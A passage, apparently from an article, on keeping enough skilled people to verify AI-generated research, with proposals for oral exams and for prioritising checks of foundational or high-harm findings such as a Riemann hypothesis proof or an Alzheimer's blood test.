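Recovery also requires people with the right skills. Jeannot warns that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to evaluate what the systems produce. Heidari and Mohseni suggest using oral examinations and live analyses to test whether students can do the core tasks of their field themselves, instead of trying to detect AI use.

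Since people can't study everything, Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings that many others depend on and those whose failure would do serious harm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the first criterion because many theorems depend on the hypothesis. Something like the Alzheimer's blood test fits the second better, since a flawed test could give patients a wrong diagnosis, while a proof that Lean has certified is very unlikely to fail.
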